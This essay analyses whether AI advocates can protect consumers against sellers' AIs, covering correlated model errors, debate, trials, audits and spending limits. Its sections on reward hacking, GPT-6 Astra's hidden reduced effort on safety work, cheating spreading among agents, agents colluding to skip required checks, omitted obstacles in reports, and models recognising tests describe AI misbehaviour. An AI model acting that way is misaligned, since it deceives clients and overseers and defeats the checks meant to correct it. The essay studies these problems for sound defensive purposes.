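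The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetrical games, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could have used it too. Christiano imagines the aligned AI working out for itself how best to gain influence, as its opponent does, rather than copying the opponent's moves.

For consumers, the assumption would mean that a person whose loyal advocate matched the seller's AI would not be at a disadvantage. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several apply directly to advocates.

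He considers alignment the most important. If developers can build very capable AIs but not loyal ones, building the most capable AI is a good strategy for anyone who shares its aims and a bad one for everyone else. To match the seller's AI, a client would have to hire an advocate she had just as much reason to fear.

Wei Dai, who suggested two of the other failures, thinks even an obedient advocate could fall behind if it relied on its client's judgement. Christiano replied that if a client expected the resources others were gathering to be more useful than her own, she would want her AI to gather the same ones, and a loyal AI would do so. Wei Dai answered that knowing which resources were more useful might not be enough, and compared the client to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that her opponent is taking better positions, but she can do nothing about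 it unless she lets her own AI choose every move. According to Herrmann and colleagues, such complete delegation requires almost perfectly shared values.

Persuasion creates another imbalance. A loyal advocate does what its client wants, so an opponent can defeat it by changing what the client wants, which wouldn't work against an AI with fixed aims. The client could protect herself by avoiding almost all outside contact, but few people would accept that. Some ideas may also be easier to persuade people of than others, regardless of merit, and people who hold the less persuasive ideas cannot copy a strategy that relies on persuasion.

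Some parties can also make threats that others can't. People need food, clean air and a functioning natural environment, so an AI that needed none of these could threaten them with an engineered plague. People might have no equivalent threat, although AI depends on complex infrastructure. A reckless minority could also threaten to destroy everything unless it received half, and a majority that cares about the world cannot credibly make the same threat.

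The argument about 99 groups also depends on people coordinating well. AIs with simple, explicit aims might quickly agree on a compromise and act together while the human groups were still negotiating. Christiano does not expect this to be a big problem, because people already have reasonable ways to govern shared resources. Customers with separate advocates would start out far more divided than his 99 groups.

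People want to spend money on things other than future influence. If an AI with 1% of the wealth devoted all of it to future influence and people devoted only a tenth of theirs, the AI would be investing 1 unit against their 9.9. It could then end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

Some critics accept most of this list and conclude that the assumption is false. One imagines a duel between two cowboys. The winning strategy is to shoot first, and a cowboy who realizes this too late gains nothing by copying it. Another reader defended Christiano by pointing out that he claims only that an equally good strategy exists, and does not recommend waiting to copy the other side. But the first critic was worried about an AI that hides until it is ready to strike, so that people do not know they are in a duel.

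Christiano agrees that the assumption is not really true. He treats it as a useful approximation, and the list of failures as a guide to what needs fixing. He also points out that a large majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. Regulators do this when they ban a hidden charge, so that customers and advocates don't have to detect it.

A majority can act in this way only if it knows what is happening, agrees that it is harmful and still has the power to intervene. A single client with an advocate lacks that power, but thousands of clients might persuade a regulator to act if their advocates pooled their evidence, as Consumer Reports proposes, and did not all overlook the same trap.

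## When the advocate shares the exploiter's faults

Suppose a lender's AI writes a loan contract with a clause that will cost the borrower £1,000, and her AI advocate approves it. The two systems may share a blind spot, so that neither recognised the harm. The lender's AI could have arrived at the clause just by trying many wordings and keeping the ones that raised profits. Or the advocate may have recognised the harm but shared an aim with the lender's AI, for instance because their developers trained both to close as many deals as possible. The two systems may also have colluded, perhaps by each agreeing to let the other's paperwork through.

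Shared blind spots, shared aims and collusion need different remedies. Pointing out a harmful clause would correct an advocate that had overlooked it, but not one that already knows about it and wants the deal signed. Stopping the advocate and the exploiting system from communicating might end collusion, but they could still have the same blind spots and aims.

### Few developers and many copies

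Human advisers share faults too. The Canadian advisers, for example, made the same investing mistakes as their clients. But someone who distrusts one adviser can usually find another with a different education and career. Switching AI advocates may help less, because a handful of companies build most of the capable models, using similar methods and much of the same text.

The advocate and the seller's AI may even be copies of the same model. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mathematical study of teams of AI agents, notes that copies with the same instructions often make the same systematic errors, which can cancel the benefit of adding agents.

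Sometimes investigators have no practical choice but to use a model that is itself under suspicion. In 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the process. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the research organisation METR had too many records to read by hand, so its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

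### What a second advocate adds

A client with two advocates escapes a trap if either of them spots it and she listens to the warning. If each advocate misses 10% of traps and their failures are independent, both miss only 1% of traps (10% of 10%).

Now suppose that half of each advocate's failures have a common cause, such as a type of clause that hardly appears in anyone's training data. This cause arises in 5% of cases, and both advocates then fail. In the other 95%, each fails on its own with a probability q that brings its total to 10%:

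0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053.

The chance that both fail is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

| Number of advocates | All fail, independent failures | All fail, a tenth of failures shared | All fail, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Adding advocates cannot reduce the failures they all share. Even when they share only a tenth of their failures, a hundred advocates do no better than two independent ones.

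A seller who deliberately designs traps makes this worse. If the seller's AI finds a clause that gets past one advocate, an independent second advocate will still catch it nine times out of ten, but if the two advocates share half of their failures, the second will catch it less than half the time.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options per question. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. A client with two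 advocates is worse off if they make the same mistake than if they make different ones, because a disagreement would at least warn her.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes than models from different companies. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. On those questions, a client who paid for a second opinion from the other model would almost never have seen a disagreement to warn her of the error.

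More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a measure that also uses the probability a model gives each option. This doesn't make capable advocates a bad choice. If each of two advocates misses only 2% of traps, at most 2% can get past both, however alike the advocates are. But a second opinion may add less as models improve. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may tend to choose them.

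Forecasts also show the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Earlier research typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters.

If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

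n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. However many forecasters there are, the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.3 for the models and 5 for the people. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other studies. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens.

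*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between small models' errors when they made rough estimates of quantities. Thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' data, errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families. The paper lists similar training text, features of the questions and errors in the answer key as possible causes of the correlation.

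Letting the models vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A client might therefore do better to look into any objection than to follow the majority, though she would have to work out which objections were sound.

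The average correlation between models can also understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that in each of two question sets, every model tested failed the same 3% or so of the questions. A standard formula based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 0.1% for one set and 0.5% for the other. The paper warns that its simple measure of correlation exaggerates this gap, but a gap remained with only one model from each developer.

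None of these studies used questions designed to exploit a client. AI shoppers do share some faults that a seller could exploit, such as preferring the first offer in Microsoft's simulated marketplace. But Claude Opus never bought the fake Christmas deal that fooled other models, so a client with a weaker advocate would have gained a lot by adding Opus.

### Approving a familiar mistake

An advocate often has to judge text that another AI wrote, such as a seller's explanation of its fees. Kim and colleagues tested how well models do this by having one model judge other models' answers. The judge had no answer key, so it marked an answer correct if it would have given the same one.

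Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it approved the mistakes it shared with them. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked them down on questions that they got right and it got wrong. A weak advocate might therefore approve a seller's false claim and reject a better adviser's correct warning.

A shared blind spot is enough to produce this, though it can look like favouritism towards other AI systems. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which language models recognised and preferred their own writing, which might be a different bias. If an advocate had both faults, a seller could exploit them by running its product descriptions through the advocate's own model.

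### Training that rewards passing the check

Developers often train models by rewarding work that passes an automatic check. A model can learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. AISI, a British government institute, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, as it reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

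An advocate and a seller's AI could end up with the same aim if they are trained the same way. Suppose their developers reward both systems whenever a customer says she is happy with a deal. Both are then rewarded when she says she is happy with a bad deal, even if they have never communicated.

But some models cheat far more than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that gave AI agents a chance to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The seven best-ranked models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a developer's choices seem to matter a great deal.

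These rates limit how often two models can cheat in the same scenario, though they don't show how often that happens. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash can both cheat in at most 0.8% of scenarios. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash must both cheat in at least 14%, because their rates add up to 114%. A client who can choose her advocate will therefore benefit more from replacing a model that often cheats than from adding another that often cheats.

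Even a low rate of cheating can matter if an advocate has many chances to cheat. Gray Swan thinks agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 independent chances.

The ranking also depends on the test. In CheatBench, run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, while Grok reached 78% and Gemini and DeepSeek 75%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. When Gray Swan measured how often hidden instructions in a document or web page could take over an agent, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but OpenAI found it more likely than its predecessor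 to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. An advocate could leave out such obstacles without breaking any rule.

In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that this predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did less work on some tasks without saying so. Its researchers wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, describing one as AI safety research and the other as AI capabilities research. The model completed 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the gap grew from almost nothing during training. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in training gave secretly reduced effort a higher score than either open refusal or full effort. OpenAI could not establish whether this grader caused the behavior. It found no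 sign of a deliberate strategy and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

An advocate might hold back in the same way on complaints against banks, for example. Its client would still receive a letter, and might never learn that the letter left out her best argument. If she consulted a second advocate built on the same model, it would probably write a similar letter, which would reassure her.

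### How one agent's cheating spreads

Advocates can also pick up faults from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. They could follow the rules by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault.

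When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Combining these figures gives a rough idea of how contact affects a second opinion. Two such agents would both cheat about 0.5% of the time if they worked separately, and about 6.6% of the time if the second could see the first one's accepted work.

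A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But a warning did much less once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, and 82% still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

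Every task in these experiments was a programming problem, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating also did not always last. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

Copies of one model can behave differently when given the same chance to cheat. Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a way to trick the proof checker, and the method spread through a shared library. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly. With the trick, they "solved" the other 34 in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. But only 14% of the agents cheated (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*), and about 24% checked suspicious proofs,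 warned others or complained. These agents failed to stop the cheating because they had no power to remove a false proof.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, suggests that training models to work in teams may teach them to comply with other agents' requests and copy their behaviour, even when those agents misbehave. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged methods on message boards. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says agents probably found the boards only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other.

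Consumer Reports proposes that advocates pool their evidence, but from a shared record that exposes wrong charges, advocates could also learn that others mark complaints as resolved without contacting the provider. Vaid's results suggest that a pool should hide bad examples, since advocates can still see the method if the examples are only labelled as rejected.

### Approving each other's work

An agent can copy another just by seeing what it has done, whereas collusion requires both to take part, though they may never discuss it. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study by Xinrui Shi and colleagues at Stanford and Georgia Tech of how collusion can start between two agents that check each other's work.

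Each agent had to see the complete log of its partner's work before approving that work. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but messages could contain only 200, so no agent could send one. The agents earned points for correct verdicts, and most of the work was correct, so following the rule meant rejecting good work and losing points.

Pairs of agents from ten models played a series of such rounds, and in 94% of the series both agents at some point approved work without the log. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated this openly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent often broke the rule first and its partner followed after seeing the reward. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same decision separately, without discussing it. *PROVE* (2026) examined the public records for another model, Qwen3.6, and found that 98 of 100 agents had written themselves a note relaxing the rule before they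 first broke it.

This is mild collusion, because the rule was impossible to satisfy and the agents were usually right about the work. But an advocate and a lender's AI could end up in a similar position if they handled thousands of loans together and each earned something for every completed deal. Both would then gain by skipping checks that slowed them down.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what would end such an arrangement. After being told that the rewards had stopped, pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents still approved each other's unchecked work in 56% of rounds, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pairs in 97% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in every round.

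Replacing one agent worked only while there was no reward. In that case the newcomer followed the rule, although its partner often kept breaking it. When the reward continued, collusion formed again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the collusion completely.

Letting the agents send complete logs also worked immediately. Cahyono then planted faulty work, and agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. They had stopped checking because they had no way to do it, and resumed when the logs made it possible. An advocate that colludes to get a bad deal through might not improve so easily.

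### Whether different systems would collude

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can avoid collusion even among AI systems far more capable than themselves. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), he argues that collusion is hard to sustain among many systems with different training, knowledge and roles. People can also limit the information the systems exchange and retain, and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' work, so that a conspiracy fails if a single member exposes it.

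The strength of this argument depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose a lender's AI needs five advocates to keep quiet about a trap, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and with ten advocates it is below 3%. If they are copies that always decide the same way, the chance is 70% however many there are. The nearly identical mistakes of the Google and Writer models suggest that hiring advocates from different companies may not be enough to avoid this.

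*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) directly tested the effect of mixing models in a market experiment. Four AI sellers, using inexpensive models from four companies, set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Lee measured the share they captured of the extra profit available from acting as a single monopoly. Four Claude sellers captured 79%, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none because they kept raising their prices too far.

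Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets where all sellers used the same model. Adding Gemini sellers tended to keep prices high, because Gemini started with the highest price and the other sellers stayed just below it. But the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, which gives Drexler some support.

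If sellers' AIs can keep prices high in this way, even loyal, independent advocates lose much of their value, just as savvy buyers do in Varian's model when sellers collude.

Lee's and Cahyono's experiments do not fully test Drexler's proposal, because their agents remembered earlier rounds and gained by going along with each other. Drexler would restrict the agents' memories and give some of them a reason to object. An advocate that earns more when it uncovers a trap has less to gain by colluding with the lender's AI than Cahyono's agents had by colluding with each other. Cahyono's finding that erasing memory ends collusion also fits Drexler's argument. But erasing memory would also hurt the client, because an advocate that forgets every past deal cannot learn which lenders to distrust.

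The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more radical objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that sufficiently capable AI systems could coordinate without shared memories or messages, by reasoning about each other's code, and that humans could not join in. Twenty such systems with different goals might cooperate at people's expense. None of these experiments tests that possibility. The Claude agents that broke the rule without discussing it show that today's models can reach the same decision separately, but those agents had the same training and reward. Yudkowsky's claim concerns systems with different goals, which would also have to predict each other well enough to trust that the others would cooperate.

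Even if Drexler is right about collusion, he has not solved the problem of shared blind spots. An advocate might be rewarded for every trap it finds and never communicate with the lender's AI, yet still approve the £1,000 clause because neither system can recognise the harm.

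## How a client can check an advocate it cannot judge

A borrower who cannot tell a good loan from a bad one may hire an AI advocate to read the contract. She probably cannot tell a good advocate from a bad one either, so she pays a second AI to check the first. But she is no better at judging the second AI, and a third would not help. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that inspects AI developers, raises the same problem about such firms in *Schellman CEO*, asking who audits the auditors.

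The chain of checkers has to end in something the borrower can judge for herself. She may not understand the contract, but she can follow an argument about one clause, see what other borrowers paid, find out who chose an auditor, or set a spending limit at her bank.

### Letting interested parties compete

Courts let each side argue its own case before a jury that may know nothing about the subject. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when such a contest should lead to the right decision. In their model, parties can withhold facts but cannot fake them.

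A savvy borrower may need to hear from only one lender. If she knows that some loans end with a large final payment, and that a lender without one would say so, she can treat the lender's silence as a warning. A naive borrower ignores whatever nobody mentions, but she can choose well without suspecting anyone if rival lenders show her the relevant facts and she adds them up. Suppose a dealer's loan comes with a £600 discount on the car and a £1,000 final payment, so an otherwise identical bank loan would be £400 better for her. If she hears only from the dealer, she learns about the discount and signs. If the bank can show her the clause about the final payment, she chooses the bank. If the final payment were only £300, the dealer's loan would be better, and the dealer could win her over by pointing to the discount.

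This works only if, for every mistake the client might make, somebody knows the missing fact, can prove it and gains by correcting her. If the bank's loan also ends with a large payment, the bank may prefer to keep quiet about such payments, much as rival hotels gain nothing by exposing each other's hidden charges. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to protect a naive decision-maker, but can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

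Somebody also has to do the work of finding the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator. In their model, the client cannot see how hard anyone has looked, so she can base pay only on her final decision.

For example, suppose there may be one fact in favour of signing a contract and one against. Looking for each takes £10 worth of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. Evidence on only one side settles the decision, but evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the client as unsure as before.

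A neutral investigator earns a bonus if the evidence settles the decision. Searching one side gives a 30% chance of that, and searching both gives 42%, because evidence for one side may cancel evidence for the other. The second search costs the investigator £10 but adds only 12 points to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus has to be about £83 to make it worthwhile. The client then pays £35 on average for £20 of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade the investigator to search both sides.

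Now suppose the client hires two partisans, each of whom earns a bonus only if she decides their way. A partisan wins only by finding evidence when the other finds none, which happens 21% of the time if they search. A bonus of about £48 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the client pays only £20 on average. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, also finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, and extends the theory to clients who can pay for evidence as well as for decisions.

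A client could use this idea by asking one AI to make the best case for signing and another to make the best case against. A bonus may not motivate the AIs, but their developers can train them to win.

### AI debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such contests as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable AIs defend different answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI picks the winner. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. A debater can also narrow a large dispute to a point that the judge can check. If the lender's AI says that a 60-page contract contains no extra charges, its opponent can point to a charge in clause 41, and the judge only has to read that clause.

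In early experiments, up to 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but it did not consistently help when everyone had the same information (recounted in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

Carro and colleagues then tested people without specialist knowledge. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development, and about half held a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41% to 58%. Another group heard a single AI defend one of the statements, and their accuracy did not improve.

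A coin toss would be right half the time, so 58% is still poor protection. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident voters, raised accuracy to 65%. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so confidence was a fairly good guide.

A client who hands the judging to a cheaper AI may end up worse off. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but made no significant difference to most of the other models when they judged without an implanted belief. It cut the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

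What the critic knows and how the judge uses it may explain some of these differences. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, so a client may not need a long debate.

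Debate can also make an AI more honest during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy fell. The researchers then added a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and did not fall afterwards.

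A skilful debater can still win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. Both debaters worked from the same evidence and had instructions not to invent any. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. That side was sometimes accusing the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the tricks helped whichever side used them, whether or not it was right.

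Ordinary debates might show a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge. But a seller's AI could select its arguments the same way. A client whose own AI argues less skilfully would then be at a disadvantage even if the facts support her case.

### When both debaters leave out the same fact

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, one debater always defended the true answer. A real client has no such guarantee. Suppose the two AIs argue over a loan's interest rate, and neither mentions that the lender is paying the dealer a hidden commission. The client may correctly decide who won the argument and still sign a bad loan. She may even feel more confident because she heard both sides.

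The debaters may not have mentioned the commission because neither knew about it. This is more likely if one model plays both parts, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Using a different model for one debater might help, and so might giving a debater access to other borrowers' loans. Or both debaters may have known and gained from keeping quiet, for instance because each earned something when the client signed. In that case the client needs a critic who earns more when she refuses to sign.

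A better judge cannot fix either problem, because the judge sees only what the debaters present.

### Comparing results across many clients

A consumer group can detect the effects of a hidden commission without knowing that the commission exists. If one advocate's clients keep paying more than other advocates' clients for similar loans, something is wrong with the advocate or with the lenders it chooses.

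The group could recruit 2,000 people who want a car loan and toss a coin to decide which of two advocates each person gets. The two sets of clients would then be alike on average in income, credit record and everything else. If the gap in what they paid was too large to be chance, it would have to come from the advocates. Comparing the advocates' existing clients would be misleading, because people with better credit records might prefer one advocate.

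How many clients the trial needs depends on how much loan costs vary. If their standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, is s and the gap worth finding is g, each advocate needs about

16 × s² / g²

clients. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard. If s is £400, finding a £50 gap takes about 1,000 clients per advocate, and finding a £10 gap takes about 25,600. A single client has no hope of noticing either one, just as the employees in Project Deal did not notice that a weaker model was getting them worse prices.

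The costs should come from lenders' or banks' records, not from the advocates. The trial also needs a third group without an AI advocate, perhaps one that simply takes the cheapest plain loan. If both advocates miss the same trap, their clients lose equally, and comparing only those two groups would not reveal the loss.

A trial can test loyalty without anyone knowing which loan is best. Liu and colleagues could separate persuasion from truth because they varied which side used the tricks. With the company's cooperation, an auditor could similarly randomize which lender pays the advocate's owner. A loyal advocate's recommendations will not depend on which lender pays.

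Rare disasters are much harder to detect. Suppose an advocate saves every client £50 but causes one in 1,000 to lose £100,000. Its clients are £50 worse off on average. In a trial with 1,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that nobody suffers the disaster, and the advocate then appears to save everyone £50. Even if one person lost £100,000, the loss might look like bad luck.

Some losses, such as those from bad pension advice, may appear only after the advocate's maker has replaced it many times. A trial can reveal an irreversible loss only after somebody has suffered it. It would also fail to expose an advocate that behaves well until people trust it with more money. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. A trial with real clients and loans would at least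 be harder for a model to recognise than an artificial one.

### Auditors whom AI companies hire

An auditor with inside access can see how a company trains its model and what the model does inside the company, which outsiders who compare loan costs cannot. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord that includes such audits. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) points out.

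The accord lets each AI company choose its auditor, so a company that dislikes one auditor's report can hire another next time, much as a bond issuer can shop for a rating. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no standard for auditors' independence, prescribes no testing method and does not require anyone to publish the results. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more truthful under random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, none of which the accord requires.

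The accord does add one safeguard, an independent committee of each company's board that receives the auditor's reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the committee also oversees the company's internal safety team. Managers would find it harder to hide a bad report that the directors had already received. But the accord does not say what the committee must do about a serious problem, and the directors work for the company too.

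A company can also influence an auditor without paying it, by controlling its access to models. NPR found that the non-profit SecureBio had reported getting four business days to test a new OpenAI model after agreeing with the company on five. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Another non-profit, METR, takes no payment from AI companies but disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Paying auditors from a central fund would therefore not be enough unless they also had a right to access the models and enough time to test them.

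New state laws fill some of the gaps. Illinois will require large AI developers to have yearly audits from 2028 by auditors with no financial conflicts of interest, and to publish a redacted report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The developer will still hire the auditor. California will make auditors register from 2029 and bar them from reviewing their own earlier work, but audits will remain voluntary, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

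It might be better for insurers to pay the auditors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute for AI audits, expects insurers to demand audits before covering AI companies or businesses that rely on AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. An insurer that has to pay for harm wants the auditor to find problems early. But it pays only for losses that somebody notices and claims, so it has little reason to look for hidden ones.

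The accord concentrates on dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, so a borrower would learn little about her advocate from even a thorough and honest audit under it. An AI could pass the tests for all of these dangers and still recommend expensive loans.

### Limits on what an advocate may do alone

A client can limit her losses without knowing whether her advocate is loyal. For example, she can tell her bank to refuse any payment above £50, even if she does not understand the loan it is for. The bank should enforce the limit, because a disloyal advocate might ignore it. But each limit also stops a loyal advocate from doing something useful.

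| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs the client |
|---|---|---|
| A spending cap | Large unauthorised payments | Good deals above the cap |
| Her approval for every payment | Payments she would recognise as wrong | Time, and offers that expire before she answers |
| Permission to read and advise only | Any payment or contract made without her | Automatic cancellations and complaints |
| A week's delay before large transfers | Sudden losses that she cannot reverse | Deals that need a quick decision |

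A cap on single payments would not stop an advocate from signing a two-year contract at £40 a month, which commits the client to £960. The cap should therefore apply to the whole commitment. It should also depend on what the client can afford to lose, not on how well the advocate has behaved so far.

Asking the client for approval protects her only from mistakes she can recognise. She may notice that a payment is going to a stranger, but if the advocate asks her to approve a loan with a hidden trap, she is no more able to spot it than she was without an advocate. She may also get used to approving everything if the requests are frequent.

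Whether to limit an advocate's powers depends on how likely it is to be disloyal. In the earlier example, a trap costs the client 100. Suppose an advocate with full powers stops 90% of traps but could take 500 if disloyal, while a limited one stops 70% and could take only 50. The limit costs her 20 if the advocate is loyal and saves her 450 if it is not, so it is worth having if the chance of disloyalty is above 20/470, or about 4%. She cannot measure that chance, but she can consider whether she could bear to lose 500.

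Kenton and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained their critic. Without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A 150-word limit stopped this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake clearly. An advocate limited to short advice would have less chance to talk its client into a bad deal, but it might also fail to explain a complicated trap.

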